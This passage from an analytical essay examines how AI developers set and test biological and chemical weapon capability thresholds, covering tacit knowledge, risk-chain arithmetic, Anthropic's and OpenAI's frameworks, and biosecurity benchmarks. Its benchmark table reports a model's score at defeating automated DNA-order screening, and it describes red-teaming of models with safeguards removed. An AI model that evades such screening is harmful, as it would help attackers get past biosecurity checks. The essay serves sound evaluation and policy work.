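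The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can do difficult laboratory work, but it is only one case, and Brent and McKelvey knew how it had ended when they chose it. It also involved chemicals, which don't die or evolve as organisms do. Brent and McKelvey's conversations with the models are good evidence that a 2024 model could describe the work. The conversations don't show whether a novice could then do it, which researchers studied in a wet-lab trial in 2025.

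### What a model can convey

Some of this disagreement arises because people use "tacit knowledge" for several kinds of know-how. Jia and colleagues distinguish weak, somatic and communal tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases add a fourth kind, the local knowledge needed to make a procedure work in a new place. Troubleshooting has a separate row because so many tests focus on it.

| Kind of know-how | What it consists of | What text, images or video can convey |
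|---|---|---|
| Unwritten tips ("weak") | Things experts could explain but often don't write down | Most of it, once somebody has explained it |
| Bodily skill ("somatic") | Touch, timing and muscle memory | Text conveys little. Video can show the movement, but the learner still has to practise |
| Local adjustment | Fitting a procedure to particular equipment and materials | Text and images can suggest what to try, but only experiments show what works |
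| Troubleshooting | Working out why something failed | A good deal, if the user can describe or photograph the problem and act on the advice |
| Team knowledge ("communal") | What a group knows together and no member knows in full | Little, since documents preserve only parts of it |

People also can't write down some of their physical skills because, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes, they may not realise they are doing something essential. A camera can still record the movements, but the viewer has to notice which ones matter. Olvera mentions AI feedback on live video as one way this barrier could weaken. Automated laboratories are another, but for now experts have to calibrate them for each new workflow.

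The know-how that takes people longest to acquire is not necessarily the hardest for a model to supply. Jia and colleagues estimate that people need years to become good at diagnosing unfamiliar failures, but models already outscore virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is largely about troubleshooting. A model can't supply manual skill, but a person may be able to develop it in a few weeks. A novice might therefore practise the manual work and rely on the model for judgement.

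This possibility is the most worrying for anyone who relies on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Whether it would work depends largely on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about recognising bad advice. The red-teaming of Mythos 5.1 supports her point, since less knowledgeable users carried the model's errors forward. But even a novice can tell that something went wrong when an experiment visibly fails, and models will probably make fewer errors as they improve.

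### Do the chances multiply, or does only the weakest step count?

Suppose an attack has five steps, with success chances of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the steps are independent, the chances multiply and the attacker's overall chance is 0.036. Doubling the 0.2 or either 0.5 doubles the overall chance. If only the weakest step counts, the overall chance is 0.2. Doubling the 0.2 still doubles it, but doubling a 0.5 has no effect.

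| Change | Total if the chances multiply | Total if only the weakest step counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.2 |
| One 0.5 rises to 1 | 0.072 | 0.2 |
| Both 0.5s rise to 1 | 0.144 | 0.2 |
| The 0.2 rises to 0.4 | 0.072 | 0.4 |
| The 0.2 rises to 1 | 0.18 | 0.5 |

The same evaluation result, a rise in novices' success at one step from 0.5 to 1, can therefore mean that the overall chance of success doubles or that it doesn't change. In the last row, the overall chance stops at 0.5 under the weakest-step model because other steps have become the weakest. A developer who watches only the initially hardest step could miss this shift.

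If the chances of success at each step multiply, better information raises the overall chance of success even when skill is the weakest step, because it helps the minority of attackers who have the skill. People who dismiss help with information because "the real bottleneck is skill" are assuming, often without saying so, that only the weakest step counts.

The two models differ only in whether they assume that the same people succeed at every step. In the weakest-step model, a hundred would-be attackers could be ranked from most to least able, with the same ranking at every step. The top twenty pass the hardest step. They are also among the top fifty, eighty and ninety who pass the other steps, so twenty attackers succeed. Helping the bottom fifty through one of the 0.5 steps does not change that number, because they still fail the hardest step. If success at one step is instead unrelated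 to success at any other, the chances multiply and fewer than four of the hundred succeed on average.

Real attackers' skills are presumably partly correlated. Someone who is good at laboratory work is more likely than average to understand the papers too. Multiplying a mixed population's average chances of success at each step therefore underestimates how many people would complete every step, and it can overestimate how much help at one step would add.

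People with more ability can also be more likely to attempt an attack. Righetti estimates that about 20 percent of people with doctorates in laboratory biology could do the laboratory work for an attack, compared with 1 percent of people with science or engineering bachelor's degrees and 0.1 percent of a further 200 million people. He also estimates that about 0.3 per million of the people with doctorates would try each year, compared with 0.03 and 0.01 per million for the other two groups. Calculating each group separately and adding the results gives about 0.017 attempts a year by people who could do the work. Averaging ability and intent over everyone before multiplying them gives about 0.005, less than a third as many.

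### Layers of defence

Many of the experts Righetti interviewed preferred a "Swiss cheese" model to the idea of a single decisive step. In this model, each layer of defence is a slice with holes, and an attack gets through only where the holes line up. Removing one slice raises the risk, though by less if the others are strong, and removing several can multiply the increase.

Some of the slices have nothing to do with the attacker's skill. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a June 2025 roundtable of more than fifty experts, groups defences into upstream (such as limits on what a model will do), midstream (such as checks by gene synthesis companies) and downstream (such as detecting and responding to an outbreak). Participants thought safeguards on models were necessary but insufficient. An evaluator who leaves out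 the other layers may overestimate what a capable model makes possible, but it is also a mistake to count on those layers without checking that they work. The roundtable's example was BioWatch, a US system for detecting biological agents in cities, which had so many false alarms that people lost trust in it.

Having several layers is much less reassuring when a general assistant can help an attacker through more than one of them. Righetti therefore "stacks" capabilities, estimating the risk from a model that helps with both laboratory work and operations, and then from one that also helps people find new pathogens.

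If the chances of success at each step multiply, testing each kind of help separately and adding the results would underestimate their combined effect. In the five-step example, doubling the chance of success at one step raises the overall chance by 0.036, so two separate tests would suggest a combined increase of 0.072, but doubling both chances together raises it by 0.108.

### Choosing a theory, or testing several

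The threat model narrows down which step is likely to hold attackers back. A virologist with access to a university laboratory already has plenty of hands-on skill, so the barrier is more likely to be detection or inexperience with a particular organism. Hands-on skill is a much more plausible barrier for a novice. For a well-funded cult with a violent leader, the barrier may be organisation.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley suggests asking of any new technology which stage of development it makes easier, whether the benefit extends to other stages, what complications it brings, and whether using it requires expertise of its own. She would answer these questions by observing what scientists who use AI tools can do and where they get stuck. This would be much better than guessing, but it would be a poor way to learn about novices.

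An evaluator could also test the theories against each other by dividing novices into four groups and giving them all the same harmless laboratory task. One group gets complete instructions that experts have checked, another gets several weeks of practice, a third gets both, and the fourth gets neither. If instructions alone double the success rate, practice alone doubles it, and the two together quadruple it, the multiplying model fits well. If instructions help only the people who have practised, hands-on skill was the bottleneck. Running each group with and without a language model would show which shortage the language model makes up for, but the resulting eight groups would need far more participants than the usual two.

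An evaluator who can't run such an experiment can still work out what a result would mean under each theory. Suppose a model helps a great deal with information and planning but hardly at all with manual work. This result is reassuring about novices if manual skill is the weakest step and only the weakest step counts, but it means a substantial increase in risk if the chances of success at each step multiply. Reporting both interpretations shows readers which assumption the reassurance depends on and gives the evaluator something specific to retest with each new model. Olvera similarly notes that tests covering only written knowledge would not detect it if AI systems began to acquire tacit knowledge. The Federation of American Scientists also cautions against assuming either that impressive answers will translate into real ability or that today's bottlenecks will last.

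Evaluators should also choose their theory before they see the scores, because their interests could influence the choice. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) argue in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* that institutions need to ignore some knowledge to function, because it would undermine their goals. A developer with a model to release has a reason to believe that attackers are held back by whichever barrier the model can't lower, while an organisation that works to prevent biological attacks has a reason to think that the barriers are low.

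## Setting the capability threshold

A capability threshold is the level of model ability at which a developer will apply stronger safeguards. Publishing it before seeing any results is one way for the developer to avoid picking a convenient theory later. Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy around such "if-then" commitments in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic's announcement of the policy's third version (2026).

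### The current wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. For models that reach CB-1, the company plans to maintain AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who is exempt from them, and security against model theft. For CB-2, it plans protections that are at least as strong and cover more uses.

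OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical must also have them during development, and OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified those safeguards. The current definitions of the levels date from April 2025, but in August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

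| Threshold | Whose ability | Compared with what | How much help | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Not stated | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and use it | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a world-leading specialist | Comparable to Covid-19 or worse |
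| High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables" them to create a known threat | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Critical | An expert, or the model working alone | Not stated | Enables the expert to develop a new threat, or completes the laboratory work for a new or regulated one without people | Possibly millions of deaths |

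Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for chemical and biological weapons if the help it gives people with low to medium resources would result in additional expected harm on a severe scale.

### What the phrases leave open

Anthropic and OpenAI both pair novices with known weapons and experts with new ones. A trained virologist who wants to copy a known weapon fits neither pair, but resembles some of the lone attackers Righetti worries about. The safeguards for CB-1 may still stop the virologist, since filters apply regardless of the user's training. But a developer who tests only for these pairs could miss that a model helps virologists long before novices can rely on it.

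OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 captures gains that build up over several releases. Suppose each new model makes novices 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the one before. After five releases they are about 7.6 times as likely to succeed, but a developer who compares each model only with its predecessor would never see their chances double. However, a fixed baseline gets harder to reproduce every year, because a control group in 2026 has to do without AI tools that people now use routinely.

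OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It must first judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

The wording on the amount of help is much vaguer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, objects that High could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Both readings of the sentence are reasonable. Righetti's 20 million people with science or engineering bachelor's degrees are roughly the group in question, so the first reading means 2,000 people and the second means 20 million. If the people whom the model enables attempt attacks at Righetti's rate for the whole group (0.03 per million each year), a capable person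 would attempt an attack about every 17,000 years under the first reading and about every 20 months under the second.

High also requires less of the attacker than CB-1 does. A novice who can create a dangerous agent without knowing how to use it would count towards High but not CB-1. The difference matters if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that making an agent is only the first stage of making a weapon.

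Anthropic describes catastrophic risks as the most severe ones, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. If "catastrophic" means the same in CB-1, a chemical attack that killed five thousand people would probably not qualify, even though CB-1 names chemical weapons. The same attack would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But OpenAI prioritises biological tests and uses them as indicators for chemistry too, so it could overlook a model that was much better at chemistry than at biology.

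### The theory in CB-2

CB-2 describes a model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic considers "currently the primary barrier" to new weapons. A model meets this description if a well-resourced team could use it for all the work, from weapon design to deployment, that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

The CB-2 threshold assumes that a lack of specialist expertise holds attackers back, and it is useful only to the extent that this is true. The Soviet programme employed many specialists, but by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, bad organisation still held it back. If organisation is the real barrier, a model could replace the specialist without making the team much more dangerous. Another model might make the team far more dangerous by managing the project well, but it wouldn't cross CB-2 because the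 team would still need its specialist.

Anthropic adopted this wording on May 26, 2026. Its earlier definition of CB-2 was closer to that of CB-1. In the February risk report, Anthropic defined CB-2 as the ability to "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, make and use weapons that could do damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

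The revision made the threshold stricter in one respect and looser in another. A model that lets a team with its own specialist finish three years of design work in one is surely a significant help, but it no longer crosses the threshold because it hasn't replaced the specialist. A model that can replace the specialist now crosses the threshold even if the weapon would be no worse than Covid-19, whereas the old wording required a far worse weapon.

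In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of Anthropic's August 2026 report, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the new version considers only the replacement of scarce expertise and leaves out other routes to a new weapon. Anthropic says it changed the wording to follow the threat model more closely. The February report partly supports this, since Anthropic had already compared the model's role there to that of a team of world-class experts helping with ideas, design and repeated improvement. Anthropic also acknowledged in that report that it had not worked out which kinds of help mattered most, and that the threat was hard to connect to any test.

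The new wording is easier to test. An evaluator could give recent PhDs the model and a harmless design problem, then check whether their work matches a leading specialist's. But Mowshowitz's objection still seems right, because a threshold that is easy to test can miss a danger it doesn't describe. Anthropic could meet the objection by keeping the specialist test and also treating the threshold as crossed if the model greatly speeds up a team with its own experts.

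### Ratios, success rates and the number of thresholds

A developer can define a threshold by how much a model improves people's chances of success or by how many people succeed with it. The CB-1 threshold is based on improvement. The High threshold uses both criteria, since the model's help must be "counterfactual" and must also enable novices to create something.

Developers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on whether their threshold uses relative improvement or the absolute success rate. For example, one developer might act when a model doubles novices' success rate at a task, and another when at least 5 percent of novices succeed with the model. A model that raises success from 0.1 to 0.4 percent would cross only the first threshold, while one that raises it from 4.5 to 5.5 percent would cross only the second. The second model is more harmful because it adds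 ten successful people per thousand, compared with three for the first. But the second developer would also act on a model that added nothing if 5 percent of novices could already do the task without it.

Risk depends on how many additional people succeed and how many of them would attack. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to this because it defines the threshold by additional expected harm. However, no test of a model can show that the model has reached that threshold, because the test can't measure how many people want to attack.

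Developers also have to choose how many thresholds to set. In March 2025 Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. A few weeks later OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels because they did not affect its decisions. More thresholds let a developer strengthen safeguards gradually, but each adds another boundary to dispute. Anthropic said in its March update that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

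### Ruling in and ruling out

When tests don't settle whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a developer can wait to act until they show that the model has the capability, which is called ruling it in. Or it can act as soon as tests can no longer rule the capability out by showing that the model lacks it. The same results can lead to opposite decisions under these two policies.

Anthropic acted on the second policy when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version then in force, committed the company not to deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Since October 2024, the policy had also required anyone who wanted to release a model without extra safeguards to make a positive case that it was far enough from each threshold.

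For Opus 4, Anthropic could no longer make that argument. In its trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reported that participants with the model scored much higher than those with only the internet, and that their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. The trials tested only whether participants could write a good plan, not whether they could carry it out, so they did not show that the model had reached the threshold, the forerunner of CB-1. Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

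Nine months later, in the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still had "high uncertainty" about whether its models met CB-1. If it had waited for proof, it would presumably have gone those nine months without the protections.

A simple calculation shows when acting on doubt makes sense. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, H the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having when

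p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

If the safeguards cost a fiftieth as much as the harm they would prevent, a developer should adopt them once the probability of that harm exceeds 2 percent. Someone who insists on 90 percent confidence before adopting them is in effect assuming that they cost nine tenths as much as the harm.

The burden of safeguards depends on how much they block. In 2025 Anthropic's safeguards covered a narrow class of harmful information, and the company found the burden on its operations reasonable. Safeguards against new weapons would have to cover much more of ordinary biology. In February 2026 Anthropic said that blocking every relevant use could seriously set back beneficial research, and that it did not know whether this would be worthwhile for society. A developer may therefore reasonably want more evidence before acting on CB-2 than on CB-1, but it should say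 roughly how much more.

Ruling out also becomes less informative as models improve. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue strongly that the risks are low. Passing these tests doesn't show that the risks are high either. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and says slower studies haven't resolved it, partly because stronger models are available by the time a laboratory trial ends. Once every new model is in this zone, they all get the safeguards, and CB-1 no longer distinguishes between them.

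A developer that is unsure whether a model has reached a threshold can also take only some of the precautions it promised for models that have. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI tightened security and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. The framework has the same rule for biology.

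### Words that no score can settle

Two evaluators can agree on every result and still disagree about whether a model would "significantly help" someone, because the phrase doesn't specify what score counts as significant help. Developers have to choose numbers to reach a decision. In one trial connected with new weapons, people with PhDs used a model to plan a difficult piece of virology, and Anthropic treated an average of at least 1.8 critical failures per plan as enough to rule out the capability. The wording of the threshold doesn't imply 1.8 rather than 1 or 4. On a test of creative biology, Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than four times as high as people with PhDs, but Anthropic considered this weak evidence because it was unclear how scores on the test related to the threshold.

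OpenAI chooses scores in advance, called "indicative thresholds", that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. A group of company leaders then reviews the results and applies "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Using judgment is sensible because a flawed test shouldn't decide the matter by itself, but it means outsiders can't work out the decision from the scores. OpenAI acknowledges that its assessments of the High level in biology depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

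### Redrawing the thresholds

Anthropic has made several changes to its thresholds, how it tests for them, or what it does when a model reaches one. It gives reasons in its published change log and in the announcement of the third version.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from the threshold | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious |
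| May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | The main danger is many people using an unguarded model, which theft is less likely to cause than a failure of the safeguards |
| February 2026 | Separated its own plans from its recommendations to the whole industry | Thresholds were ambiguous, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone |
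| May 2026 | Rewrote CB-2 | To follow the threat model more closely |

In October 2024 Anthropic also dropped a rule that its tests should leave a sixfold buffer between a model and the threshold. Anthropic said in its version log (2026) that it could not confidently predict how large a buffer it needed with its methods. But uncertainty about how large a safety margin should be is usually a reason to make it larger.

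One objection is that a company's promise means little if the company can rewrite it just before having to keep it, and the timing of the changes gives this some support. The exception for insiders took effect in the same month as the ASL-3 protections. The new CB-2 came into force in May 2026, and in June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is close to the old wording of CB-2, but that wording also required weapons far worse than Covid-19, so Mythos 5 might not have crossed the old threshold either.

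Developers can reasonably reply that they learn most about a threat as models get close to posing it. A threshold from 2023, when language models were little more than chat programs, would be a poor guide to systems that can operate laboratory software. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical, so a revision in 2026 was not a surprise. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version of its framework by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed.

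That record allows a partial remedy. When a developer changes a threshold, it could judge its next few models under both the old and new wording and publish both verdicts. If the verdicts agree, the timing of the change hardly matters. If they differ, readers can see which safeguards the old wording would have required.

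## Choosing benchmarks that stand for steps in the threat model

Evaluators have to turn a capability threshold's description of a danger into questions they can grade. They usually pick a step in the risk chain, such as working out why an experiment failed, and look for a harmless task that requires the same skill. They then write questions about that task, decide how to grade the answers, and give the test to human experts for comparison.

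### From a step to a score

Even a test built around a particular step, such as SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, leaves out much of that step. SecureBio chose methods that could serve harmful as well as beneficial research but excluded overtly hazardous material, so the test's 322 questions do not cover the most dangerous topics. Every question was also written by someone who knew which details mattered, whereas a novice whose experiment has failed may photograph the wrong thing or forget to mention the detail that would explain the failure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) included users by comparing novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. The Virology Capabilities Test also does not require anyone to carry out the advice.

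The way evaluators mark the answers also affects how large the gap between models and experts looks. On the virology test, a model has to select all the correct statements in a list. Suppose each list has five statements, and someone judges each one correctly 74 percent of the time, independently of the others. That person gets the whole question right only 22 percent of the time (0.74⁵), which is about what the experts score. The best models now score about 61 percent, which would take about 91 percent accuracy on each statement. The models are clearly better, but in this example their lead is about 39 percentage points when whole questions are marked and about 17 when each statement is marked separately.

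Guessing is nearly useless in this format, because five statements allow 32 possible answers. On an ordinary multiple-choice test with four options, someone who knows 60 percent of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 70 percent.

Open-ended questions also prevent lucky guesses, and they look more like what a user would ask. But grading the replies is slow and expensive if specialists do it. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tried an automated grader on step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures. They concluded that a language model could give relevant instructions, but that they needed a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy. One difficulty was writing marking rules that accounted for the order of the steps, because a grader that ignores it could give full marks to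 instructions that would fail.

### The benchmarks in use

The best-known early benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), dates from 2024 and tests knowledge, with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests practical research skills. Its ProtocolQA section tests whether models can find and correct errors in written laboratory procedures.

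OpenAI uses an open-ended version of ProtocolQA. Its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 also lists TroubleshootingBench and a test called "Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting". The latter's name is somewhat too broad, since no written test can cover manual skill.

More recent benchmarks give an AI agent tasks to do on a computer. The tasks in ABC-Bench include designing DNA fragments and writing code for a laboratory robot. ABLE has nine tasks in which the agent uses biological AI tools to design proteins. RAND tested whether seven agents could choose a suitable tool for a task, which is an earlier step in such work, and then studied how they used two particular tools. These tests suit the threat that the Frontier Model Forum describes, in which one agent coordinates several tools across a whole project.

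The table gives the latest scores, all from 2026 except those for benchmarks marked as history. A dash means a score is missing. Scores on SecureBio's four knowledge tests exclude refused questions, and the November scores come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

| Step or barrier | Benchmark | What it asks, in general terms | Expert baseline | Latest model score | What it leaves out |
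|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | WMDP | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | — | Saturated (history) | Whether anyone could act on the knowledge |
| Following a procedure | ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench | How to correct a written procedure | — | Original version saturated (history) | Noticing at the bench that something is wrong |
| Troubleshooting | OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench | Why laboratory work failed and what to change | — | — | Carrying out the advice |
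| Troubleshooting in virology | Virology Capabilities Test | Practical questions with images | 21.6% | About 61% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November) | Carrying out the advice, and overtly hazardous topics |
| Everyday laboratory methods | Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Practical questions on standard techniques | All experts scored below the model | 56.2% (GPT-5.5, April) | Manual skill |
| Work with high-concern pathogens | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical questions about selected pathogens | All experts scored below the model | 64.7% (GPT-5.5, April) | Getting hold of a pathogen, and manual skill |
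| Scarce specialist knowledge | World Class Bio | 96 open-ended questions that few people can answer | All but one expert scored below the model | 53.2% (GPT-5.5, April) | Whether the knowledge would help an attacker |
| Design work on a computer | ABC-Bench | Three tasks in DNA design and laboratory automation | The median expert scored below the model | Above the median expert (GPT-5.5, April) | Most physical work |
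| Building biological AI tools | ReproBAIT | Rebuild a published tool from the scientific papers | 100% matches the published tool | 77.9% to 106.6%, depending on the task (GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, November) | What someone would do with the tool |
| Checks on DNA orders | Advanced Screening Evasion | Whether an agent can defeat automated screening | — | 69.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, November) | Checks on who is ordering |

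The expert baselines are less precise than they appear because SecureBio often gives an expert only some of the questions. For example, the only person who scored higher than GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio had answered two questions.

Small differences between models' scores also need careful interpretation. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test. If we treat the 322 questions as a random sample of those SecureBio could have written, a score near 60 percent has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The comparison is more precise than this suggests because both models answered the same questions, but a three-point difference is still no reason to change an assessment of the risk. On SecureBio's other knowledge tests, the newer model did slightly better on the one about high-concern pathogens and worse on the remaining two.

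Nearly every row in the table concerns scientific knowledge, laboratory advice or work on a computer. No row covers raising money, managing a team or working for months without attracting attention, though failing at any of these may be what stops a real attacker. Part of the reason is surely that questions about these tasks are harder to write, since no expert can mark the answers right or wrong the way a virologist can mark explanations of a failed experiment.

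The field also depends heavily on one organisation's choice of questions. According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all cited its benchmarks or evaluations in model cards or risk frameworks. If those tests all miss the same dangerous capability, all five companies could report reassuring results that are wrong.

### Starting from a breakdown of the attack

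Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, try to avoid these gaps by listing what an attacker has to do before they write any questions. Their framework has five levels:

1. Categories are the broad activities in an attack, such as producing an agent.
2. Elements are the parts of a category, such as small-scale production.
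3. Tasks are specific pieces of work within an element, such as deciding what staff it requires.
4. Queries are questions that an attacker might have while doing a task.
5. Prompts are the exact words that an evaluator gives the model. One query may need several.

Every prompt therefore belongs to a known task, and an evaluator can add up the results by task, element or category to see where a model would help most.

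The framework is a response to three faults that Ackerman and colleagues find in existing benchmarks. One is that a long list of unrelated questions doesn't show how the correct answers fit together. In their hypothetical example, a model answers only a quarter of the questions on tacit knowledge correctly, but those answers together form fairly complete instructions for one task, so the low score understates the risk.

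A single score for the whole chain cannot show which steps a model can help with, whether the chances of success at each step multiply or only the weakest step counts. If a benchmark has ten tasks with ten questions each, a model that answers five questions correctly on every task scores 50 percent, and so does one that answers all ten correctly on five tasks and none on the rest. The first model might leave a novice stuck on every task. The second could guide someone through half of them, which may be all the help a partly trained attacker needs.

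Long lists can also exaggerate progress. If ten or twenty questions depend on the same skill, a model that acquires it will improve on all of them.

Benchmarks also seldom distinguish between attackers. Ackerman and colleagues think WMDP concentrates on sophisticated threats, whereas a small group of extremists would ask basic questions about a much simpler weapon. They also think low-skill attackers are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model. But many of these attackers' questions would be the same as a beginner's innocent ones, so a test built on them can't easily separate dangerous help from ordinary teaching.

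Finally, many steps in an attack fall outside biology. Ackerman and colleagues include among the steps choosing a target, avoiding detection, and deciding whether to attack at all, a decision that access to a capable model might influence. They say that models gave a lot of operational help in several cases in their earlier experiments, but they don't publish the details for security reasons.

They also want only prompts that ordinary search tools cannot answer, so that the benchmark measures uplift. The filter is sensible, except that, as they note, a model also helps if it finds public information much faster than a person could. The filter would need regular checking because search tools change.

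The framework's weak point is its breakdown of an attack into steps. If the breakdown omits a step, no prompt will cover it, and the neat hierarchy may make the benchmark look more complete than it is. Ackerman and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody who develops these benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack. Developers have to rely on past cases and deduction, and a determined attacker may think of something else. The pilot also covers only bacteria, so its results would be little evidence about viruses or toxins.

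### Starting from the attackers

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses fewer steps to get from threats to tests. For each kind of risk, it considers the setting in which people use the model, who or what poses the threat, and which capability would make the harm possible. For biology, it justifies its choice of tests with Rose and colleagues' tiers of attackers. The lab then sets a "yellow line", an early warning based on a concrete threat scenario, and a "red line", an outcome it considers intolerable.

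This produced two biological tests and one chemical test, which the lab used on 18 models in mid-2025. One biological test covers troubleshooting of laboratory procedures, on the theory that such help could significantly lower the technical barriers for people attempting complex weapons. The other covers hazardous knowledge and reasoning. The lab rated the models as lower risk for troubleshooting than for hazardous biological knowledge. These models are now old, but the difference shows why the choice of bottleneck matters. Someone who thinks attackers lack information would find these results more worrying than someone who thinks attackers lack help with failed experiments.

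The questions here are hard to connect to a particular attacker. Ackerman and colleagues can trace a prompt to the task it serves, whereas a general troubleshooting score could apply to almost any attacker who reaches the laboratory. The threat model behind the choice of benchmarks was too coarse to help interpret the scores, and Shanghai AI Lab was suitably cautious in its conclusions. It could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks, and it said that any stronger claim would require detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment.

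### Tests for skilled users and new weapons

OpenAI's recent tests show how the choice of benchmarks changes with the threat model. Troubleshooting questions fit its High level, which concerns novices and known threats. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes preparations for the Critical level, which concerns experts and new threats. The company held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, who helped it choose five bottlenecks to monitor: creative ideation, novel design, wet-lab assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation.

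Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) had separate sections for tests of the High and Critical levels. It also had several new exploratory assessments, which *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes at length.

Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict the result of an experiment, using 21 unpublished results that OpenAI collected from seven academics. The model is given a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, and estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. This ability could be very useful to a skilled team with ten ideas and the time to test three, but would be of little use to a novice copying a known weapon, who needs an established procedure to work. Because the results are unpublished, they can't have been in the model's training data. But 21 results are too few to measure accuracy precisely. If a model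 called 14 of 21 independent results correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 43 to 85 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected from guessing.

EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent new computational methods for biology, with tasks on subjects such as protein stability and gene regulation. OpenAI scores a method's accuracy on data the model hasn't seen, and grades its novelty separately. This is a good idea because otherwise a novel method that fails or a standard method that works would count as creative. The argument linking the test to the threat is much weaker. OpenAI reasons that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate, and it tests creativity on computational problems because it can check the answers. But a model could do very well on these problems and still be poor at inventing anything that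 has to work in a living organism.

To test laboratory automation, the company Sequitur Research gave GPT-6.2 Astra a simulated project that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, all with harmless organisms and without further guidance. The simulation assumed a well-equipped, advanced facility, so the result is weak evidence of what a lone attacker could do at home. A simulation also contains only the problems its designers thought to include. OpenAI says it does not yet have an indicative threshold for a worrying result, so no score on this test could have changed its decision by itself.

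The card also describes a red-teaming exercise on creative ideation. Two leading experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without safeguards to look for new threats, and found it weak at combining known ideas into novel ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI had told the experts to use minimal, open-ended prompts, like someone without specialised knowledge who is looking for ideas, whereas the Critical level concerns experts. An expert who supplied part of the idea and spent a week challenging the model's answers might get much further.

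None of these four assessments covers operational assistance, although it is one of the five bottlenecks.

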